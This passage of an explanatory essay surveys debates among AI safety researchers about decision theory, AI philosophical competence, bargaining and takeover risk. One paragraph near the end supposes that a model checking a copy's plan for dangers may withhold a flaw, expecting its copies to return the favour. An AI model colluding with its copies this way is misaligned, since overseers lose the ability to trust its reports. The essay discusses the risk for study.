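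Another reply is that a machine can't get philosophical questions wrong if they have no right answers. DiGiovanni suggests that a lack of right answers would give us more reason to work on these questions ourselves. We would need to decide which ways of approaching them we endorse before handing them to agents smarter than us, much as we would with our preferences.

We could also leave the questions to people, perhaps to a large population of uploaded human minds. But someone would have to choose whose minds to copy, and competition might favour philosophical views for reasons other than their merit. Giving AI systems better intuitive judgement could make their conclusions hard to check. *Tentatively against making AIs wise* points out that the network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo can rank moves but can't explain its rankings. Similarly, the reasons an AI system gives for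 a philosophical intuition might not be what produced it. For wisdom concepts, people would then be unable to check either the system's results or its reasons.

### How urgent is decision theory?

Dai has described an early concern, which he associates with Yudkowsky and LessWrong, that people had to solve decision theory fully before building very powerful AI. Otherwise, the AI might fall for an acausal threat, get into a commitment race or be unable to cooperate with other AI systems. Critics find this priority surprising because they consider these dangers exotic and much less urgent than stopping AI systems from taking over. They also think a system that could improve itself might well fix its decision theory before anyone extorted it. One critic thought an aligned superintelligence that used causal decision theory had more than a 99% chance of leading to a good future.

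Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein did much of their work, also studied decision theory because they thought the strange recommendations of CDT and EDT revealed gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. Without this understanding, they thought, developers would be "flying blind". Stopping people from building CDT into machines was not their main aim. One comparison was with rocketry, where knowing the law of gravity doesn't tell an engineer how to build a rocket but makes it much easier to predict which designs will work.

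Yudkowsky added that developers should understand a theory one step more sophisticated than the one they use, so they know what they are giving up. For example, if they build a limited causal agent, they need to know which thoughts would be dangerous for it.

Sceptics of this research doubt that it will apply to the first powerful AI systems, which may work very differently from the ideal reasoners it studies. They also expect those systems to be only somewhat more capable than humans, so ordinary methods could make them safe enough to help with the theory before anyone builds much stronger ones. This argument is convincing if the first systems make no decisions that can't be undone and give good philosophical advice. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag behind their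 ability in coding, mathematics and science.

Dai doubts that humans will solve decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, he says we should therefore make sure that any potentially superintelligent AI can find and fix flaws in its own decision theory. He compares this to factoring a large number, where looking for an algorithm is much easier than finding the factors by hand. Here, the algorithm would be a good general method for doing philosophy. He guesses that humans are already close enough to such a method to reach it through further reflection, but he doesn't think this is true of our decision theory.

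A commenter replied that if we can't verify that a system is free of flaws, we can hardly trust it to remove them. The commenter could accept an exploitable system that would repair itself within 100 years, provided nobody exploited it first, but saw no reason to give up on building one without flaws. Dai answered that we have no formal definition of a flaw, and any definition might itself be flawed, so we could never prove that we had found them all.

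Another commenter objected that this is circular, since we would need a safe AI to solve decision theory and a solution to decision theory to make the AI safe. Dai sees no feasible alternative. He would prefer everyone to stop building such systems until people had finished the research, but he doesn't expect that to happen. He thinks that without help from superintelligent AI, philosophy would fall disastrously behind other kinds of progress. Yudkowsky had earlier doubted that anyone could know a program would answer a philosophical problem correctly without knowing how to solve the problem themselves. He compared this to claiming to have written a program that would solve free will after a thousand years of computing.

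Preventing a takeover doesn't necessarily prevent the worst outcomes. Kokotajlo wouldn't be surprised if solving bargaining mattered even more than giving AI systems the right values, because a system with our values that got into fights with systems that held many other values might be worse than one that only wanted paperclips. But humans manage reasonably well without having solved bargaining. He notes that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping for ransom is rare because governments suppress it. Dai is less reassured, because future threats may be very different from those that humans have learned to handle.

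The two concerns also overlap. Developers may use one copy of a model to check another copy's plan for dangers. If the model reasons evidentially, it may not report a flaw because it expects its copies to do the same for it.

Even someone who thinks takeover is far more urgent could take some precautions with little effort. DiGiovanni suggests at least instructing aligned systems to be cautious about difficult decision-theoretic problems, especially when they think they have to decide without consulting humans. The humans would also have to know enough to give useful answers. He thinks work on making cooperative commitments credible may need to start earlier, because it takes time and alignment alone doesn't achieve it.

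Dai no longer necessarily wants philosophers to start by trying to solve such problems directly. Because so few of them work on AI safety, he would first have them help AI researchers, decision-makers and the public recognise the problems.
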